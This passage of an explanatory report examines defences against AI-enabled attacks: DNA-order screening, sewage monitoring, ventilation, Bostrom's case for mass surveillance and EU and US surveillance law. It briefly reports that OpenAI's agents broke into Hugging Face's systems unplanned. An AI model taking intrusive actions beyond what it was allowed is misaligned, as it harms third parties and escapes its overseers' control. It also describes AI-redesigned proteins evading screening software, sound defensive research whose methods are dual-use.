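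Careful attackers are probably underrepresented in the record. Suppose there were 100 AI-run attacks, 80 by careless attackers and 20 by careful ones, and researchers learned of half the careless attacks but only one in 20 of the careful ones. They would know of 41 attacks, only one of them by a careful attacker. Anyone judging from the known cases would conclude that AI-run attacks are nearly always clumsy, even though a fifth of them were not. Google's remark about noisy tools may be accurate for the tools its analysts have seen but too optimistic about the rest.

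The exposed folders do have one advantage over victims' reports in that they record failed attacks. A company may never know that its firewall stopped an attack, and if it does know, it has little reason to publish anything. Without the PaperCut attacker's files, nobody outside the operation would have the breakdown of 291 failed attempts.

Most of the analysis comes from GreyNoise, Blackpoint, Elastic and Google, which all sell security products or services and benefit commercially from alarming reports. GreyNoise and Blackpoint traced the PaperCut attacks to the same internet address and the same two flaws, so the basic facts are fairly reliable. GreyNoise's count of 440 installations is harder to check.

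METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so the account of the alarm on 27 June and the decision to carry on comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake that made it look worse. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios interpreted OpenAI's report as an admission that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

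These accounts are good evidence of how particular controls worked or failed, but they cannot show what share of AI-run attacks ordinary defences stop. Measuring that for PaperCut would require a survey of all its customers, including those the agents never reached, that recorded when each one patched, whether its server was on the internet and what rights the program had.

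## Biological defences: screening orders, detecting outbreaks, blocking spread

An attacker can't copy a pathogen the way the agents in the PaperCut campaign could copy one exploit to hundreds of servers, with almost no effort. Whether or not AI helped plan the attack, the attacker still needs the materials and laboratory skills that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. If a pathogen then escaped, it would have to spread through air, touch, food or water, as natural diseases do, so defenders can also act at that stage without knowing who designed it.

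Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of DNA orders.

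### How a supplier checks an order

Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies. A researcher sends a sequence, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a key chokepoint because it turns a digital design into a physical thing. Concern about misuse is older than today's AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount that scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002 and that private groups had developed screening software for DNA companies by the middle of that decade.

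The supplier's software first compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It compares the DNA and the protein the DNA would produce, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution exists and whether the stated purpose is plausible. If the software finds a match, an employee investigates before the supplier makes anything. A vaccine laboratory can usually explain in one email why it ordered part of an influenza gene, while a new customer with no laboratory probably can't.

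Nearly all customers are legitimate, so screening has the same base-rate problem as network monitoring. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that when one research group tested BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, on average 34 per cent of its results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a sequence of concern. Some false flags arise because regulated organisms also have thousands of harmless genes. Each false flag delays an order and takes up the time of someone who understands the biology.

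The larger weakness is that many suppliers don't have to screen orders at all. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that members of an industry consortium follow a common protocol, but that this is "largely an honor system". A company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders others refuse. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so American rules alone would leave a large part of the market uncovered.

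Suppliers that agree to screen orders may still do it badly. In 2023, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The pieces were harmless on their own, but the test suggests screening was catching much less than its reputation implied.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screen and a criminal tries five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one doesn't screen is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But if the first company that screens reports him to the police, his chance of success falls to 20 per cent, because his first choice must be a supplier that doesn't screen. Reporting therefore matters nearly as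 much as coverage. So does secrecy about which companies are lax, which is another of Sentinel's aims.

### Who has to screen

The United States first tied screening to research money in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework called for suppliers to check each stretch of 200 *nucleotides*, the letters of the genetic code, with a change due in October 2026. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework before then.

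The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether the checks work, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

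The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Older machines stay as they are, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

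The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it mostly applies to people whose employers already supervise them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also criticises the 50-nucleotide threshold, because someone could split an order into shorter pieces and buy them from several suppliers. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027. NIST has much to do before then, and Drew Endy of Stanford University says funding for that work is uncertain. He still calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

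Two bills would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, whoever their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. California has a similar bill, AB 1864, but a customer could avoid a state law by ordering from elsewhere.

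The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would oblige suppliers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines to screen orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before it becomes law. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but doesn't compel them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will adopt them to keep selling to American laboratories. That seems likely for large exporters, but a small company with no American customers has no such incentive.

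### When AI redesigned the proteins

Compulsory screening would still depend on software that can recognise a dangerous order. A team led by Microsoft scientists tested such software by using AI to disguise dangerous proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape into which the chain folds. AI design tools can replace many of the amino acids while trying to preserve the shape, which is useful for making better medicines. The new protein may do the same job as the original but look quite different to a program that compares sequences.

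In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available software to design variants of known proteins of concern, more than 75,000 of them according to heise online's *Study*. They then tested which variants four commercial screening systems flagged, without making any of the proteins.

According to Microsoft's summary of the study (2025), thousands of variants got past the screening software. The developers updated their tools and the team repeated the test. The updated tools flagged 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The software's suppliers had distributed the fixes before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

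The experiment tested only whether software recognised the designs, so it doesn't show that any of the missed ones would have been dangerous. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, scientists have confirmed the function of only some such redesigned proteins in the laboratory. Many would probably not work. The 97 per cent figure also applies only to variants from the design tools the team chose, and the updated software might miss variants from a later tool more often.

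A follow-up study made the test harder by cutting the redesigned sequences into short fragments. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, two of the four updated tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. This is encouraging for the new American threshold, but Monrad and colleagues say scientists have since become better at assembling genomes from very short pieces, so checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also think many current screening procedures may need further fixes because of AI agents.

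The screening software was meant to be neutral about who had written a sequence. It compared every order with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and its developers assumed that a dangerous order would resemble something in it. That assumption held fairly well while people had to alter proteins slowly, by trial and error. Attack signatures on computer networks have the same weakness, because they also rely on new threats resembling earlier ones.

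The natural remedy is to judge a sequence by what its protein would do, as *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes. This is much harder than comparing letters. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, considers predicting dangerous proteins that don't yet exist a significant challenge. Software that could do it would probably use AI, so the defence would rely on AI while still applying to threats from any source.

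Customer checks avoid part of the problem, because they can expose a false address even when the ordered sequence is new. They can't replace sequence screening, because a real scientist at a real university can order something dangerous, on purpose or by accident. Screening software also needs regular updates, which someone has to fund and test, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues. Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted synthesis screening for years, say they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable.

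### Finding an outbreak in sewage or swabs

Gronvall calls screening only one of many measures, since there are other ways to modify a pathogen and natural epidemics don't involve an order. Another layer of defence is therefore to detect the outbreak itself. Most public health laboratories test for specific diseases with a chemical probe that matches a known sequence. These tests are cheap and sensitive. In San Diego, sequencing the coronavirus in wastewater revealed new variants up to 14 days before patient testing did. But a probe for one virus doesn't detect others.

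*Metagenomic sequencing* reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. A laboratory takes sewage from a treatment plant, extracts the DNA and RNA, and reads hundreds of millions of short fragments, called *reads*. Software removes the reads it can identify as bacteria, food plants or human cells, then counts the remaining sequences and compares the counts with those from earlier weeks. In the early stages of an epidemic, infections multiply by a fairly steady factor, so a sequence that appears 3 times one week and then 6, 12, 24 and 48 times in the following weeks deserves attention even if nobody knows what it is.

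The same pattern can have ordinary causes, such as a seasonal vegetable that carries a plant virus or bacteria growing in a pipe. An analyst has to assemble the reads into a longer sequence and work out what kind of organism it comes from. Finding the same sequence at several treatment plants would make a local cause less likely.

The main difficulty is that human viruses make up a tiny share of sewage. Simon Grimm and colleagues at MIT and the non-profit SecureBio combined four sets of sewage data with estimates of how many people had been infected. When 1 per cent of the population caught the coronavirus in a week, between 0.38 and 240 sequencing reads in every billion came from the virus, depending on the study. Differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods seem to explain much of that range.

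The table uses those two extremes to estimate the weekly cost of collecting 100 reads of a similar virus at one site. The estimates assume that reads rise in proportion to infections and that a billion reads cost $1,000, and they exclude the costs of staff and sampling.

| New infections in the week | Most sensitive study | Least sensitive study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people | about $420 | about $263,000 |
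| 0.1% | about $4,200 | about $2.6 million |
| 0.01% | about $42,000 | about $26 million |

With the best methods, a city could afford enough sewage monitoring to detect a new virus when about one person in 1,000 was catching it each week, or about 1,000 new infections a week in a city of a million. With the worst methods, doctors would probably notice the virus first, unless it took a long time to make people ill, which is when sewage monitoring would be most valuable.

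Laboratories can cut costs by using probes to capture the viruses they care about before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the cost of detecting a coronavirus-like outbreak, before it had infected 0.01 per cent of people, by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes match known viruses and their relatives, so using them may make the system worse at finding something unfamiliar. Like DNA screening, the cheaper method depends partly on knowledge of past threats.

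Nasal swabs contain a much larger share of respiratory virus than sewage, but each one comes from a single person. If 0.1 per cent of people are infected, 300 swabs have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one from an infected person, and 2,100 swabs have an 88 per cent chance. Laboratories can pool swabs and sequence them together to save money. An American programme that pooled swabs from volunteers at airports found the BA.3 coronavirus variant 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. The programme was looking for a known virus, and only among travellers who agreed to take part. Sewage sampling needs no volunteers and combines material from thousands of people, although monitoring whole populations raises its own privacy questions.

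Delay reduces the value of either method. If infections double every three days and two weeks pass between sampling and a confirmed warning, the number of people infected grows about 25-fold before the warning arrives. Officials then need time to act on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, about two months before most European countries closed their schools.

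### Masks, ventilation and ultraviolet light

Barriers to spread work without a list of known threats, and they can start working before anyone has identified the disease. They also don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, the epidemic shrinks once transmission falls by more than 60 per cent. Two measures that each independently block 40 per cent of transmission reduce new infections per case to 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the outbreak eventually dies out. A hacker, by contrast, can overcome a partial barrier by trying more often.

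Masks filter the air that people breathe in and out. An N95 respirator stops at least 95 per cent of test particles of the size that is hardest to filter, provided air doesn't leak round the edges. Gholamhossein Bagheri and colleagues in Germany calculated an upper limit on the risk of infection when an infectious person talks to someone nearby for an hour. The limit was below 30 per cent if both wore surgical masks, and 0.4 per cent if both wore well-fitting FFP2 respirators, the European near-equivalent of the N95.

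Results outside the laboratory are much weaker, mainly because people wear masks badly or not at all. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, researchers gave out free masks and encouraged people in randomly chosen villages to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. A 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials concluded that masks in the community probably made little or no difference to confirmed influenza or coronavirus infections, though Cochrane's editor-in-chief later described the evidence as inconclusive. Most of these trials tested advice to wear masks, often surgical ones, during ordinary outbreaks. People might comply far more in a lethal epidemic, but only if they had good respirators, which means buying and storing them beforehand.

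Ventilation works without anyone remembering to use it. The *Wells–Riley equation* estimates the chance that someone sharing a room with infectious people becomes infected:

P = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt* / *Q*)

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* the time in hours and *Q* the volume of clean air supplied per hour. The table applies the formula to a 200-cubic-metre classroom where one infectious pupil spends five hours and each person breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour.

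| Air changes per hour | Risk at 20 doses an hour | Risk at 200 doses an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 92% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |

The equation applies equally to natural and engineered viruses, but more infectious pathogens require much more clean air. A field study in Italy's Marche region compared coronavirus infections in over 10,000 classrooms, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. Pupils in the ventilated rooms had at least 74 per cent less risk of infection. The researchers did not assign the ventilation at random, so those schools may also have been newer or more careful. Heating or cooling extra outside air also costs money, so some buildings filter and recirculate indoor air instead.

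*Far-ultraviolet light*, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates airborne microbes. The outer layers of skin and eye absorb most of it, so lamps can run within exposure limits while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues in Britain released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and switched on five lamps. The level of live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4 per cent, which would otherwise have required about 184 air changes an hour. In the classroom above, adding even a tenth of that effect to the existing one air change an hour would cut the risk from the more infectious disease from 92 to about 12 per cent.

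Nobody has shown a comparable fall in human illness. A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four South Australian care homes found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, perhaps because residents also infect one another in places without lamps. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in the air, so the rooms still need ventilation. Lamps in schools and offices don't stop people from infecting their families at home, where they spend long hours close together and rarely wear masks.

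## General monitoring of people and its legal limits

*General monitoring* means watching all traffic, orders or people, not only those already under suspicion. Defences that detect attackers or outbreaks need information, much of it about people who have done nothing wrong, whereas ventilation protects a classroom without anyone collecting information about the pupils. How intrusive general monitoring is depends largely on what is monitored.

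### From machines to people

| What the monitor watches | Example | What it can catch | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A refrigeration controller's connections | An attack on that equipment | Very little, unless a person uses the machine |
| Goods and money | DNA orders, bank payments | Preparations that need those goods or that money | Customers' work, purchases and debts |
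| Anonymous populations | Sewage | Harm that is already spreading, whatever its cause | The health of a district, or sometimes of one building |
| Identifiable people | Messages, movements, conversations | Plans, before anyone has bought anything | Nearly everything |

A store can record all of a refrigeration controller's connections without harming anyone, but an office laptop's connections may show that an employee has been reading about bankruptcy or cancer.

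American financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000. A criminal can split a deposit to stay under the threshold, much as he could split an order for DNA, so banks also look for patterns across smaller payments. This catches more criminals but requires banks to monitor every customer more closely.

Sewage monitoring is anonymous only if enough people share the sewer. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found coronavirus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested the 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two infected students without symptoms. Finding them may well have prevented an outbreak, but a laboratory could also test the same sample for illegal drugs.

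Watching identifiable people could in principle expose a plot at the earliest stage, but it would miss some attacks. For example, the evidence of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was in the machines' logs. Nobody had planned the break-in, so even a complete recording of what OpenAI's staff said and did would have contained no plot.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for monitoring everyone, though he stops short of recommending it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that these materials are so hard to make.

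He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom blames three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would now mean over 8,000 people.

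Most remedies fail in the glass-and-metal case. Keeping the discovery secret wouldn't work because other scientists would make it again, and nobody could remove glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. The state would therefore have to detect and stop each attempt during the preparations.

Bostrom describes a hypothetical monitoring system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom calculates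 that the system would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether the benefits of mass surveillance outweigh its dangers. He warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellion, that a majority could impose its beliefs on others, and that people who feel permanently on the record might become guarded and bland. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and better tracking of materials, though he expects these to cover only some of the possible dangers.

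The case for watching everyone is strong only if the attack has no chokepoint. Against biological weapons, checks on orders and laboratories are a much less intrusive defence, but they would stop working if someone found a method that needed only what most people have in their kitchens. Nobody knows how likely that is, and Bostrom accepts that the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

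### Testing Bostrom's replies

Nearly all alarms would be false, as they are on computer networks, because attackers are so rare. Suppose the tags wrongly flagged each of 8 billion wearers once a year. That would produce about 22 million false alarms a day. At five minutes each, about 230,000 officers could review them, and the world could afford that many. But if the system also flagged each of 8,000 plotters once a year, only one alarm in a million would be real. An officer who reviewed 96 alarms a day, 250 days a year, would see a real one about once every 42 years and might well not recognise it.

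Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities the public would accept many mistakes, even the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, staying within that ratio requires a test that wrongly accuses at most one innocent person in 10,000. A test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would send 80 million innocent people to prison, or 10,000 for each plotter. The tags would do less harm, because an officer could clear up many mistakes by asking a question.

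Governments also tend to find new uses for data they already have. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace people exposed to the coronavirus. In January 2021 it admitted that police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then limited that use to seven kinds of serious crime. Bostrom replies that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. But he also expects the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, which would require the wider use that critics fear.

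A later government might abuse a monitoring system that a well-meaning one built. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials recorded religion in the population register, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews. Bostrom accepts the danger, but argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built during a crisis. That depends on the later government being satisfied with the careful system rather than extending it.

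He also suggests building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off, because the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. Nobody could hand out 8 billion tags in that time, so people would have to be wearing them already. A hostile government could switch them on just as quickly.

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to avoid giving one body control of all the data. The system would run only if several independent parties agreed, and each official would see only what the task required. This would stop a single corrupt official, but not a government that appoints or intimidates all the parties, because their checks would then all fail from the same cause.

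Stored data also attracts thieves. Intruders stole background-check records on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which discovered the theft in 2015. In 2024, hackers linked to China entered American telephone companies' networks and copied information that investigators had requested under court orders. A worldwide archive of video from inside people's homes would be a far more valuable target.

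### What European law forbids

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to companies that carry or store other people's information, from internet providers to social networks. Article 8, which restates a rule from 2000, forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on these companies to monitor that information or look for signs of illegal activity. A company may still choose to search its own service if no other law prevents it.

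In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice applied the older rule to Scarlet, a Belgian internet provider. A Belgian court had ordered Scarlet to stop its customers sharing pirated music, which would have meant filtering everyone's traffic indefinitely at the company's expense. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow such an order.

Authorities can still order a company to act against specific illegal content or to supply information about specific users, under conditions set by the next two articles of the Act. In 2019 the Court of Justice also held that a national court could order Facebook to remove copies of a defamatory post about an Austrian politician, and versions with essentially the same meaning, provided that software could find them without Facebook having to judge each one. The difference between such an order and general monitoring is small, since finding every copy of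 one post may require checking all posts, though only for that content.

Article 8 does not govern intelligence agencies. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose judgments bind 46 countries, ruled on their surveillance in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). British agencies had been copying traffic from internet cables and searching it with *selectors*, such as email addresses. The judges accepted that a state may use this *bulk interception* to find threats it doesn't yet know about. They reasoned that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from copying traffic to searching it to having an analyst read a message, and they required safeguards at each stage. The court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors, and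 nobody had to approve selectors linked to a particular person before they were used.

The Court of Justice is stricter with laws that make companies keep data on all their customers. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it ruled that states can't require telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records to fight crime. States may require this for a limited period, subject to review by a court or independent body, when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A permanent precaution against inventions nobody has made yet, like the one Bostrom considers, would be hard to justify under that exception.

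### The dispute over scanning private messages

Since 2022 the EU has been negotiating a permanent law on child sexual abuse material. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control". A messaging company can search messages for abuse in three ways. It can compare images with a database of *hashes*, digital fingerprints of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse. It can look for new images with a classifier, an AI model trained to recognise abuse. Or it can use software to find patterns in conversations that suggest *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sex.

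The European Commission's original proposal would have let an authority order a company to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months and for grooming for up to 12, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. These orders could have covered encrypted services. In a leaked 2023 opinion, lawyers for the Council, which represents the member states' governments, warned that such scanning might violate the essence of the right to privacy. The governments later dropped compulsory scanning and backed voluntary scanning by companies.

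Article 8 doesn't prevent voluntary scanning, but another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages. Since 2021, companies had relied on a temporary exemption to scan messages. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

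Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that in July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject a new exemption and 276 voted against rejecting it, but rejection at that stage required 360 votes. The exemption therefore passed, and it lasts until 3 April 2028. Parliament did exclude messages with *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) acknowledges that this scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. Companies must immediately delete data in which they find nothing suspicious, and delete the rest within 12 months. An employee must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it, but a match with a known image doesn't need this check.

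Supporters point to the scale of the abuse. The Commission says that reports of newly created material rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. But reports also rise when companies search harder. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern when the old exemption was about to expire, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Orders against named suspects can't fully replace general scanning, because they don't help police find offenders nobody suspects.

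About 600 scientists signed an open letter against the scanning on 1 December 2026. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they argue that offenders can easily evade hash matching and that it can lead to false accusations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, considers hash matching effective and respectful of privacy. The scientists say nobody can build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a service that carried 100 million harmless photographs a day would wrongly flag a million of them. The required human check would keep most of these from the police, but strangers would have to look at a million private photographs a day.

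The case for scanning is therefore much stronger for known images than for the other two, and the negotiators disagree over whether to allow scanning for more than known images. In late November at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for all three, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known material in the messages of specific users, and to require prior approval.

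The governments' ambassadors discussed the matter on 2 December, and the next negotiations with Parliament were due on 8 December. A deal was far from certain, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but the German bar association warned that a new proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, would remove the explicit protection for these messages. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028.

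### The American contrast

US foreign-intelligence law protects Americans and foreigners differently. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Each year, a special court approved the categories of target and the procedures. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, up from almost 292,000 in 2024, according to Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026).

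An analyst has to choose each target, so this is not general monitoring in the strict sense. But when an American writes to a target, the message goes into the same database, and officials could search that database for the American without a warrant. They reported 7,724 such searches in 2025, though critics say the FBI has made others it did not report.

Some lawmakers from both parties want to require court approval for each search. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency lawyer, who objects to requiring a second permission to look at information the government already holds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that agencies have extended what began as a counterterrorism power to drugs, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress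 Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026).

Section 702 expired in June 2026. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November its supporters hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill. Surveillance may have continued after the lapse, because earlier legislation lets collection go on until the court's latest yearly approval runs out. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of Section 702's weaker protection for foreigners.

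### Monitoring that reveals less

*Aggregation* means publishing or keeping only totals. It fails to protect privacy when groups are small or someone can compare two totals. If a company reports 41 employees with a certain illness in May and 42 in June, and only one person joined in between, colleagues may guess who is ill. Adding a small random number to each total makes such guesses unreliable, but it also hides small real changes, including the first few cases of an outbreak. Totals can still stigmatise a whole neighbourhood.

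*Short retention* limits what a thief or a future government can find. It does not protect against someone who misuses the data on the day of collection or copies it before it is deleted. It can also weaken security, because a company that deletes its logs early may be unable to trace how a long intrusion such as BRICKSTORM began. A company could keep machine logs for years and delete the contents of messages quickly, since the logs usually reveal less.

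*Processing on the device* means that a phone checks its owner's data and reports only what it finds. In August 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photographs to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with hashes of known abuse images. Apple could examine an account's suspect photographs only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks, researchers had made harmless images that produced false matches. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

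Apple's design would have kept most people's photographs private from the company, but owners could not have checked what the list contained. The scientists who wrote to the EU in December 2026 warn that a government could use similar software to find memes that criticise it, according to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*. Apple had planned to use only hashes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, which would have made it harder to tamper with the list, but still possible if the governments cooperated.

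*Searches that reveal only a match* can keep both the data and the list secret. In one method for DNA orders, the customer's software converts a sequence into a number *x*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends *x*ᵃ to the screening service. The service raises this to its own secret power *k* and returns *x*ᵃᵏ. The customer's software removes *a*, leaving *x*ᵏ, and compares it with a list of dangerous sequences that the service has scrambled with the same *k*. The method uses a form of arithmetic in which recovering *x* from *x*ᵃ is infeasible, so the service can't read the order and the customer can't read the list.

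SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses a more elaborate version. The method finds only sequences that the service has listed, including variants it has predicted. A customer could also discover what is on the list by submitting guesses, so the service has to check each customer's identity and limit their searches.

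## What AI adds to defensive tools

Most of the defences described so far work without AI, but AI can do some of the tasks they require, such as searching code for flaws or sorting alarms. How much it helps depends on the kind of AI in the tool and on what the tool is allowed to do without human approval.

### Classifiers, advisers and agents

A *narrow classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to answer one question, such as whether an email is spam. It returns a label or a score. A *language model that advises an analyst* answers many kinds of questions in ordinary words, and the analyst decides what to do. An *agent* also takes actions, such as changing code or disconnecting a machine.

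Suppose a laptop in a hospital's accounts office starts copying thousands of files at night. A classifier scores the event 0.93, and a fixed rule sends everything above 0.9 to an analyst. An advising model shows the analyst that the files are going to an address nobody at the hospital has contacted before, and recommends taking the laptop offline. An agent looks up the address, checks the neighbouring machines and takes the laptop offline itself. A single product may combine a classifier, an advising model and an agent.

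| Task | Narrow classifier | Advising language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Ranks code by risk | Explains suspicious code | Runs the program and builds an input that breaks it |
| Writing fixes | Little use | Suggests a change | Edits, rebuilds and tests the code |
| Sorting alerts | Scores each alert | Summarises the logs | Gathers evidence and closes alerts |
| Isolating machines | Triggers a fixed rule | Recommends isolation | Disconnects the machine |
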